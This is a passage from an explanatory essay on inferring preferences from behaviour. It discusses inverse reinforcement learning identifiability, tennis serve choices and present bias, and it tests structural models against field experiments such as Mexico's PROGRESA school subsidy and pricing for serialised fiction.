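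A constructed example shows how complete the confusion can be. A risky first serve goes in 50% of the time and wins 80% of the points when it does, while a safe one goes in 90% of the time and wins 55%. If the first serve misses, the player wins half the points on the second. The risky serve therefore wins 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65% of points, and the safe one wins 0.495 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 54.5%. With a shock scale of 0.1, a player who knew these win rates and cared only about winning would choose the safe serve 26% of the time.

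Suppose a player chooses it 72% of the time. Any of the following would produce exactly this behaviour:

- **A planning error.** The player ignores the second serve and compares 0.40 with 0.495.
- **A wrong belief.** The player takes the second serve into account but believes that it always loses, which leads to the same two numbers.
- **An unusual reward.** The player has accurate beliefs and plans correctly, but finds a missed first serve as unpleasant as losing half a point. This lowers the value of the risky serve from 0.65 to 0.40 and of the safe one from 0.545 to 0.495.

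The right advice depends on which explanation is true. A player with the wrong belief needs to see the statistics, and one who ignores the second serve needs to be reminded of it. A player who hates missing is already choosing well, and a coach who insisted on the risky serve would help that player win more but make them less happy.

Watching the player in a new situation can help. If practice raises the success rate of the second serve from 50% to 60%, the player who hates missing will use the safe serve only 63% of the time, while the player who ignores second serves will not change. The player with the wrong belief might do either, depending on whether they notice the improvement.

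### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. A researcher who knows the policy perfectly still has to divide it into these two parts.

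Without assumptions about the planner, any reward is compatible with any observed policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and produce that policy regardless. Observing more environments can resolve the ambiguity between shaped rewards, but it need not resolve this one, since the same argument applies to a policy that covers all of those environments. Whatever a helper does on the expert's behalf, some reward that fits the expert's behaviour makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

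A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They then list three explanations that are absurd but short:

1. The person has no preferences, and the planner simply produces the observed actions.
2. The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
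3. The person loses 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any correct explanation has to generate the policy, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines to that shortest program, so it is about as short as any explanation can be. Even if the shortest program for a tennis player's serves derives them from a wish to win and some particular biases, an absurd explanation can run the same program and relabel its output.

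Reversing the signs of both parts also adds almost no complexity. The claim that a server wants to win and chooses fairly well explains his choices no better than the claim that he wants to lose and chooses very badly. Simplicity gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

The argument is only partly formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and a language could be designed to make the sensible explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a reasonable language would not do this. They conclude only that behaviour and a preference for simplicity are not enough to infer the reward, and that researchers must add what they call normative assumptions about the reward or the planner. Economists who assume optimal choice and rational expectations already make such assumptions. The argument gives no reason to think these are wrong, but it does mean that a good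 fit cannot show that they are right.

### When the behaviour model is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, examine when an approximately correct model of behaviour leads to an approximately correct inferred reward. They compare the reward a researcher infers under one model of behaviour with the true reward of a person who behaves according to another. The assumed model is robust if the two rewards are guaranteed to be close.

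Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards by removing shaping terms and rescaling what is left. They rescale because doubling every reward changes the numbers but not which policy is better. The distance lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. If the behaviour model is correct, the softmax models covered so far reach a distance of 0 in the environment observed. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the behaviour model can produce very large errors in the reward.

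For example, suppose a person prefers the left of two options by 0.01 units and σ is 1. The softmax rule predicts that they choose left 50.25% of the time, but a slight habit of going right lowers this to 49.75%. A researcher who does not know about the habit will infer that the person prefers right by 0.01. A change of half a percentage point in the choice probability thus reverses the inferred ranking of the options, which puts the inferred reward at the maximum distance of 1 from the true reward.

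The rescaling partly explains the size of the error here. Someone who acted on the wrong reward would leave the person only 0.01 units worse off per choice. A habit this weak would not reverse anything where the stakes are large compared with the shocks. Skalse and Abate's definition lets the researcher restrict the possible rewards in advance, and requiring a minimum size for the stakes would exclude examples like this one.

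Other errors are serious even when the stakes are high. Skalse and Abate also study wrong values for parameters such as the discount factor. In the data on sick employees, changing this factor alone reversed the estimated preference between working and staying at home. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2020 finding by Freedman and colleagues that a wrong assumption about which options a person considered can be catastrophic. A researcher would make this error by assuming that a Go player had considered every legal move.

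### Three ways to add information

Rawat and Rust cite the tennis study as an example of how knowing the reward makes it possible to infer an expert's beliefs. But a known reward is not enough by itself. With 298 states and three directions, the server's choices provide 596 independent probabilities, while his beliefs consist of 1,788. Anderson and colleagues could estimate the beliefs only by assuming that they followed a pattern with 32 parameters. They also used the same parameters to fit the actual outcomes of the serves. The estimates are therefore a compromise between what the server seems to believe and what really happened, and his true beliefs could be further from the facts than the estimates suggest.

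A more direct approach is to ask players what they believe. If Federer said that he expected to win equally often in every direction, that would support the distorted-beliefs explanation. If he gave the correct percentages and still served as he does, the cause would have to be his planning or his reward. The tennis study relied on records of play and did not survey beliefs. An experiment with a college team, *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026), compares players' stated aims with realised and optimal ones. A full test would need to measure both where players aim and what they expect to happen.

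The remaining approach is to model particular biases explicitly. Present bias is the usual example. A present-biased person gives everything after today an extra weight κ below 1, on top of ordinary discounting. Suppose exercising lowers utility by 6 on the day and raises it by 8 the day after, κ is 0.7, and ordinary discounting over one day is negligible. Today the benefit counts as only 5.6, so the person stays at home. If they consider exercising tomorrow instead, both effects are in the future and count as 4.2 and 5.6, so they plan to go, but when tomorrow comes they face the same choice as today and stay at home again.

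A researcher who assumes ordinary discounting will conclude that someone who never exercises values the benefit at less than 6. Evidence of commitment can correct this mistake. A present-biased person who foresees the problem would pay up to 1.4 units for a contract that forces them to exercise tomorrow, while someone who dislikes exercise would pay nothing. However, a present-biased person who wrongly expects to go anyway would not pay either, so the researcher can infer little from the absence of such contracts.

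Armstrong and Mindermann note that Evans and colleagues have inferred biases of this kind together with preferences, but they also explain why such models still need normative assumptions. If we say that the plan to exercise reflects the person's real preference and that staying at home is a bias, we are judging which of the two choices should count, and we cannot get that judgement from the choices themselves.

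Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), mentions learning the biases from data as an alternative to specifying them by hand. Games are an obvious source of such data, because a researcher who knows the reward can study how people fall short of it and apply the result where the reward is unknown. This works only if people make the same errors in both settings. The tennis results are not encouraging, even within one sport. The model of a server who plans the whole game fits Djokovic best when he serves to Nadal, but when he serves to Federer, the data reject all three models.

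## Predictions tested in field experiments

Researchers can test a reward estimated from past choices by comparing its predictions with the results of a field experiment. In the experiment, a lottery decides who receives an intervention, such as a subsidy. The researchers estimate the reward using only people who have not received the intervention, then predict its effect by solving those people's decision problem again with the intervention in place. The two groups differ only by chance before the intervention starts, so the later gap between them estimates its actual effect.

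Predicting the results of a field experiment is a harder test for a model than fitting the data used to estimate it, because researchers often adjust a model until it fits those data. Rawat and Rust cite two models that passed the harder test, one of schooling in Mexico and one of readers of serialised fiction.

### A subsidy for sending children to school

In 1997 the Mexican government began PROGRESA, a programme that pays poor rural families whose children attend school regularly. In 1998 the monthly payments increased with the child's grade, from 70 pesos in grade 3 to 225 for boys and 255 for girls in grade 9. Together with some other aid, the payments came to about a quarter of an average family's income. The government randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the programme and 186 to serve as controls.

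In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) asked whether a researcher could have predicted the payments' effect without seeing anyone receive one. They estimated their model on 1997 data from both groups of villages and 1998 data from the control villages, and kept the treated families' 1998 choices for the test. To keep the problem manageable, they studied only couples who grew no crops for sale, 1,362 in the control villages and 1,949 in the treated villages.

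State schools charged no fees up to grade 9, so the data contained no variation in the price of schooling from which to extrapolate. But a child in school gives up a wage, and this wage varies between families. Suppose the parents earn 12,000 pesos a year, their child could earn 5,000, and the government offers 2,000 for attendance. The family has 14,000 pesos if the child attends school and 17,000 if the child works. An unsubsidized family in which the parents earn 14,000 and the child could earn 3,000 has the same options. If the two families have the same preferences, the observed choices of the second predict how the first will respond to the subsidy.

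The comparison assumes that parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of their child's earnings. It also requires that wages vary for reasons unrelated to how much parents value school. Todd and Wolpin assumed that a village's distance from a city affects wages but not those preferences.

A further difficulty is that researchers see a wage only if the child works, and only about 8% of children aged 12 to 15 did. Todd and Wolpin's check of the wage estimates covers 114 boys and 49 girls. They estimate that the average wage available to children was about a third of what working children earned. The wage variation that stands in for a subsidy therefore comes partly from the model, which overstates working children's wages by about 10% for boys and 28% for girls.

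### The parents' decision problem

In the full model, a couple decides each year whether to try for another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school, stays at home or, from age 12, works for pay. Parents value consumption, the number of children they have, and their children's time at home, school attendance and completed grades. They cannot save or borrow. Three hidden types of family differ in these preferences and in what they can earn.

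The state has to include each child's birth year and sex. Each of 30 fertile years can bring no birth, a boy or a girl, so there are 3³⁰ possible histories, or about 200 trillion. Todd and Wolpin therefore computed the expected future value at 2,500 states in each year and fitted a polynomial with about 150 terms to approximate it at the others. They worked backwards from the year the woman turns 59. Because the shocks are normally distributed, they had to use simulation to average over them.

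To predict the effect of PROGRESA, they added its payments to the family's income whenever a child attended school and solved the problem again.

### Predicted and actual effects

Nearly all children under 12 already attended school, so the informative comparisons are for older children. Todd and Wolpin's model predicted that 74.9% of girls aged 12 to 15 in the treated villages would attend in 1998, and 74.4% did. For boys, it predicted 77.1%, and 76.3% attended. The predictions were less accurate for narrower age groups. At ages 14 and 15, the model predicted that 51.3% of girls and 65.6% of boys would attend, but 57.3% of girls and 61.2% of boys did.

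A model can predict the attendance rate accurately and still get the effect of the subsidy wrong. The table shows effects on attendance in percentage points. The predictions are ranges because Todd and Wolpin applied the model to three sets of families without the subsidy: the controls in 1997, the controls in 1998, and the treated group in 1997. They also measured the experimental effect in three ways. The last column shows the 1998 gap between treated and control villages minus the 1997 gap.

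| Children | Predicted | Treated minus control, 1998 | Treated, 1998 minus 1997 | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls 12–15 | 6.4 to 10.1 | 7.9 | 11.5 | 10.3 |
| Girls 12–15, behind in school | 8.2 to 10.7 | 12.7 | 14.1 | 14.5 |
| Girls 13–15, behind, finished grade 6 | 16.2 to 25.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 | 17.7 |
| Boys 12–15 | 7.7 to 10.8 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Boys 12–15, behind in school | 10.6 to 11.8 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.0 |
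| Boys 13–15, behind, finished grade 6 | 13.7 to 19.0 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |

The predictions for girls are roughly right, though too low for those behind in school. The predictions for boys are too high in every row. For boys aged 12 to 15, a forecast of no effect would have been closer than the model's predictions to two of the three experimental estimates.

The model predicted the attendance rate for boys accurately because two errors cancelled. It estimated that the subsidy raised attendance among treated boys by 12.1 percentage points in 1998, which implies that 65.0% would have attended without it. In the control villages, 72.5% of boys attended. The model's baseline was therefore about 7 points too low, and its estimated effect of the subsidy was about 8 points too high.

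The predictions may differ from the experimental estimates partly because this sample is small, which makes the estimates imprecise. If we treat the children as independent, a 95% interval for the 1998 difference between treated and control villages runs from about −4.5 to 12.1 points for boys and from −1.1 to 16.9 for girls. These intervals contain every prediction for the two broad age groups, but they are wide enough to contain many bad predictions too. In the full experiment, which includes families with land, the effects on boys were larger than in this sample and similar to the effects on girls.

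The test was also not blind. Todd had already worked on an analysis of the experiment's effects in 2000, and she and Wolpin chose the form of the parents' reward partly by how well it fitted. They left the treated families' 1998 choices out of the estimation, but they could not ignore what they already knew about the results. *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006) is the published version of the study and includes the same test. Together, the results are decent evidence that the model captures how girls' attendance responds to money, and weak evidence that it does so for boys.

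### Forecasts without a lottery

Earlier forecasting tests had mixed results too. Todd and Wolpin describe how Keane and Wolpin estimated their model of young men's careers on choices up to age 26 and used it to forecast occupations at later ages. Compared with a model without explicit preferences, their model forecast white-collar employment better but blue-collar employment worse. A version with myopic workers gave forecasts that were not credible, which is clearer evidence against myopia than Rust could get from the bus records.

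Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise used earlier data to forecast how workers over 55 would respond to a retirement bonus their firm offered in 1982. Their structural model predicted the response better than a standard statistical model did. But the firm made the offer to all eligible workers at once, so anything else that changed that year could have affected the comparison. *Binge Consumption of Online Content* (2017) similarly checked its model's predictions after Coursera, an online course platform, changed how it released course material.

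### Readers who can pay, wait or leave

Readers of serialised fiction decide after each episode whether to continue, and on many platforms they can pay for the next episode immediately or wait until it becomes free. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, used 15 months of reading and payment records to estimate what drives these choices. The state in their model includes the text of the chapters, which is too varied for anyone to list the possible states or specify a reader's beliefs about what comes next. They used AIRL, the adversarial method that separates a reward from a shaping term, and adapted it to allow for hidden types of reader.

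AIRL's guarantee covers only rewards that depend on the state alone, which would be a poor assumption here because the reward also depends on whether the reader pays or waits. Lee and colleagues instead used leaving as the anchor action. As Rawat and Rust explain, a reader who leaves gets a reward of zero and has no further choices to make, so the value of leaving is also zero. When σ = 1, the value of any point in the story is −log π(leave|s), and the reward for reading on follows from the value identity.

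A simplified example with no payments shows what this achieves. Let β be 0.9 and suppose that 5% of readers leave after chapter 10. The value at that point is 3.00. If only 2% of the remaining readers leave after chapter 11, the value there is 3.91 and the reward for reading chapter 11 is

log 0.95 + 3.00 − 0.9 × 3.91 = −0.58

These readers get through a dull chapter because of what they expect afterwards. If 95% of readers still choose to read the chapter but 20% leave after chapter 11, the same calculation gives a reward of 1.50, so they must have enjoyed the chapter itself.

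The natural choice of zero as the reward for leaving may be wrong after a cliffhanger. Suppose that stopping at the end of chapter 11 annoys readers by 1 unit. A researcher who assumes zero will then overstate the value of that point by 1, understate the enjoyment of chapter 11 by 0.9 and overstate that of chapter 12 by 1. A writer who used these estimates to decide which chapters to improve could pick the wrong one.

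Lee and colleagues found two main groups of readers, one that pays and one that waits, which together account for most reading and nearly all purchases. They then simulated other pricing rules. Free access to weaker episodes could increase later purchases among readers willing to pay a lot, because it kept them reading until they reached episodes they would pay for. In these simulations, charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free raised revenue without reducing overall use. Changing the length of the wait could also shift readers towards paying.

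Rawat and Rust report that the model, estimated on a control group, accurately predicted how a treatment group's behaviour changed in a field experiment. They give neither the size of the change nor the prediction error, so we cannot tell whether the prediction was better than a simple guess. The Mexican study shows that an accurate overall figure can conceal substantial errors.

A separate study by Lee with Vineet Kumar and Sudhir provides some indirect evidence. An American fiction platform shortened its waits by different amounts across 10,000 series, and the study compared changes among similar series. Shorter waits increased reading. Moderate cuts could raise revenue, but drastic ones could reduce paid reading, though less so in series with strong cliffhangers. These results agree with the model's general conclusion that wait length affects who pays, but they do not test the simulated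 prices.

### Why one correct prediction does not cover other changes

Todd and Wolpin also used their model to compare measures that Mexico had not tried. The table gives the predicted long-run gain in average schooling:

| Measure | Girls, extra years | Boys, extra years | Cost per family, pesos |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual subsidy | 0.54 | 0.54 | 26,096 |
| Double the subsidy | 1.01 | 1.02 | 59,956 |
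| Grades 6–9 only, payments 43% higher | 0.68 | 0.65 | 25,193 |
| 30,000-peso bonus for finishing grade 9 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 36,996 |
| 5,000 pesos a year with no conditions | 0.12 | 0.11 | 237,000 |

Each row relies on a part of the model that the experiment tested only weakly or not at all. In the model, moving the money to the higher grades yields about a quarter more schooling for slightly less money, but this gain depends on how parents trade off one child against another, since payments for younger children help a family keep the older ones in school. The bonus works only if parents plan years ahead, whereas a monthly payment would also influence parents who care only about this year. The effect of the unconditional grant depends on how much more schooling families choose when they are richer.

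The one-year comparison also misses effects that take time to appear. If enough children leave work, employers may have to pay more for those who remain. Todd and Wolpin calculate that a 25% rise in children's wages would reduce the subsidy's long-run gain to 85% of its original size for girls and to only 69% for boys.

A field trial of a fixed subsidy cannot distinguish between observationally equivalent rewards, because they all imply the same effect. In the two-state engine example, the running-cost and penalty rewards led to different predictions only when the unreliable workshop changed the transition law.

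The equivalent test in Mexico would change what attendance leads to. About 15% of children in the sample failed their grade each year. If better teaching halved that rate, parents who mainly value completed grades would have more reason to send their children to school, while parents who mainly value attendance itself would hardly respond. Todd and Wolpin chose a reward that divides the value of schooling between attendance and completed grades. Correctly forecasting the subsidy's effect does little to show that this division is right, and a trial of better teaching would test it more directly.

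A correct prediction of behaviour does not show that people are better off. Renjie Bao studied an American platform for short dramas in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026). Bao inferred viewers' plans from the packages of credit they bought, and found that paying users watched 82.1% more than they had intended. In Bao's estimates, the extra viewing comes from temptation that lasts about 11 minutes, much longer than a one-minute episode. A model that treated all viewing as enjoyment might predict the response to a price change well, but it would count the unplanned viewing as a benefit, even though breaks and default limits improve viewers' long-run welfare in Bao's simulations.

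### The dispute over credibility

Many economists would report the experimental effect without fitting a structural model. Angrist and Pischke made the best-known case for this approach in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010). They credit the progress of empirical economics mainly to better research designs, which use lotteries or near-random events to find comparable groups. In Mexico, researchers can estimate the gap between treated and control villages without assuming anything about how parents value consumption or discount the future. Readers can see where the estimate comes from, which is hard to do with a model that has three hidden types and a polynomial of 150 terms. Angrist and Pischke accept that each such estimate is specific to a time and place, so they recommend accumulating many well-designed studies in different settings.

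Keane replied to this school of thought in *Structural vs. Atheoretic Approaches to Econometrics* (2010), arguing that all estimates rest on assumptions about behaviour, but structural researchers have to write theirs down. The Mexican experiment illustrates this, because a lottery makes the groups comparable at the start but doesn't determine what they believe afterwards. Control villages joined the programme about two years later, according to *Education Choices in Mexico* (Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago, 2009). If control families expected this and kept their children in school to benefit, the simple gap between the villages understates the subsidy's effect. Todd and Wolpin assume that families did not expect it, partly because officials took care not to tell them, and report that an earlier version of Attanasio and colleagues' work found mixed evidence.

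Keane is right that a simple comparison can hide an assumption, but the experimental estimate is still less fragile than the model's predictions. It depends on a few assumptions that outsiders can examine one at a time, whereas the predictions depend on all the assumptions in the model's structure. The errors for boys show that the model can be wrong even when its overall attendance rate looks right.

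The stronger argument for structural models is that governments have to choose between measures nobody has tried. Rust now argues, in the survey with Rawat, that credible models offer a cheap way of "crash testing" such measures before anyone adopts them. Rawat and Rust concede that the predictions depend on assumptions that are hard to verify, and claim accuracy only when those assumptions are at least approximately correct. That is a large condition, because researchers usually can't tell whether it holds until someone has tried the measure. Two successful examples are also weak evidence of how often such predictions fail, particularly if researchers are less keen to publish the failures.

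An experiment can also help estimate the model instead of testing it. Attanasio and colleagues include the treated families' choices in their estimation, which lets them drop the assumption that parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of a child's wages. They argue that the effects of changing the programme's structure cannot be evaluated without such a model. However, the treated families' choices can then no longer serve as an independent check. A researcher with enough villages could estimate the model on some of the treated villages and test it on the rest, but only for the same subsidy. Testing it on a different payment schedule would require villages that received that schedule.
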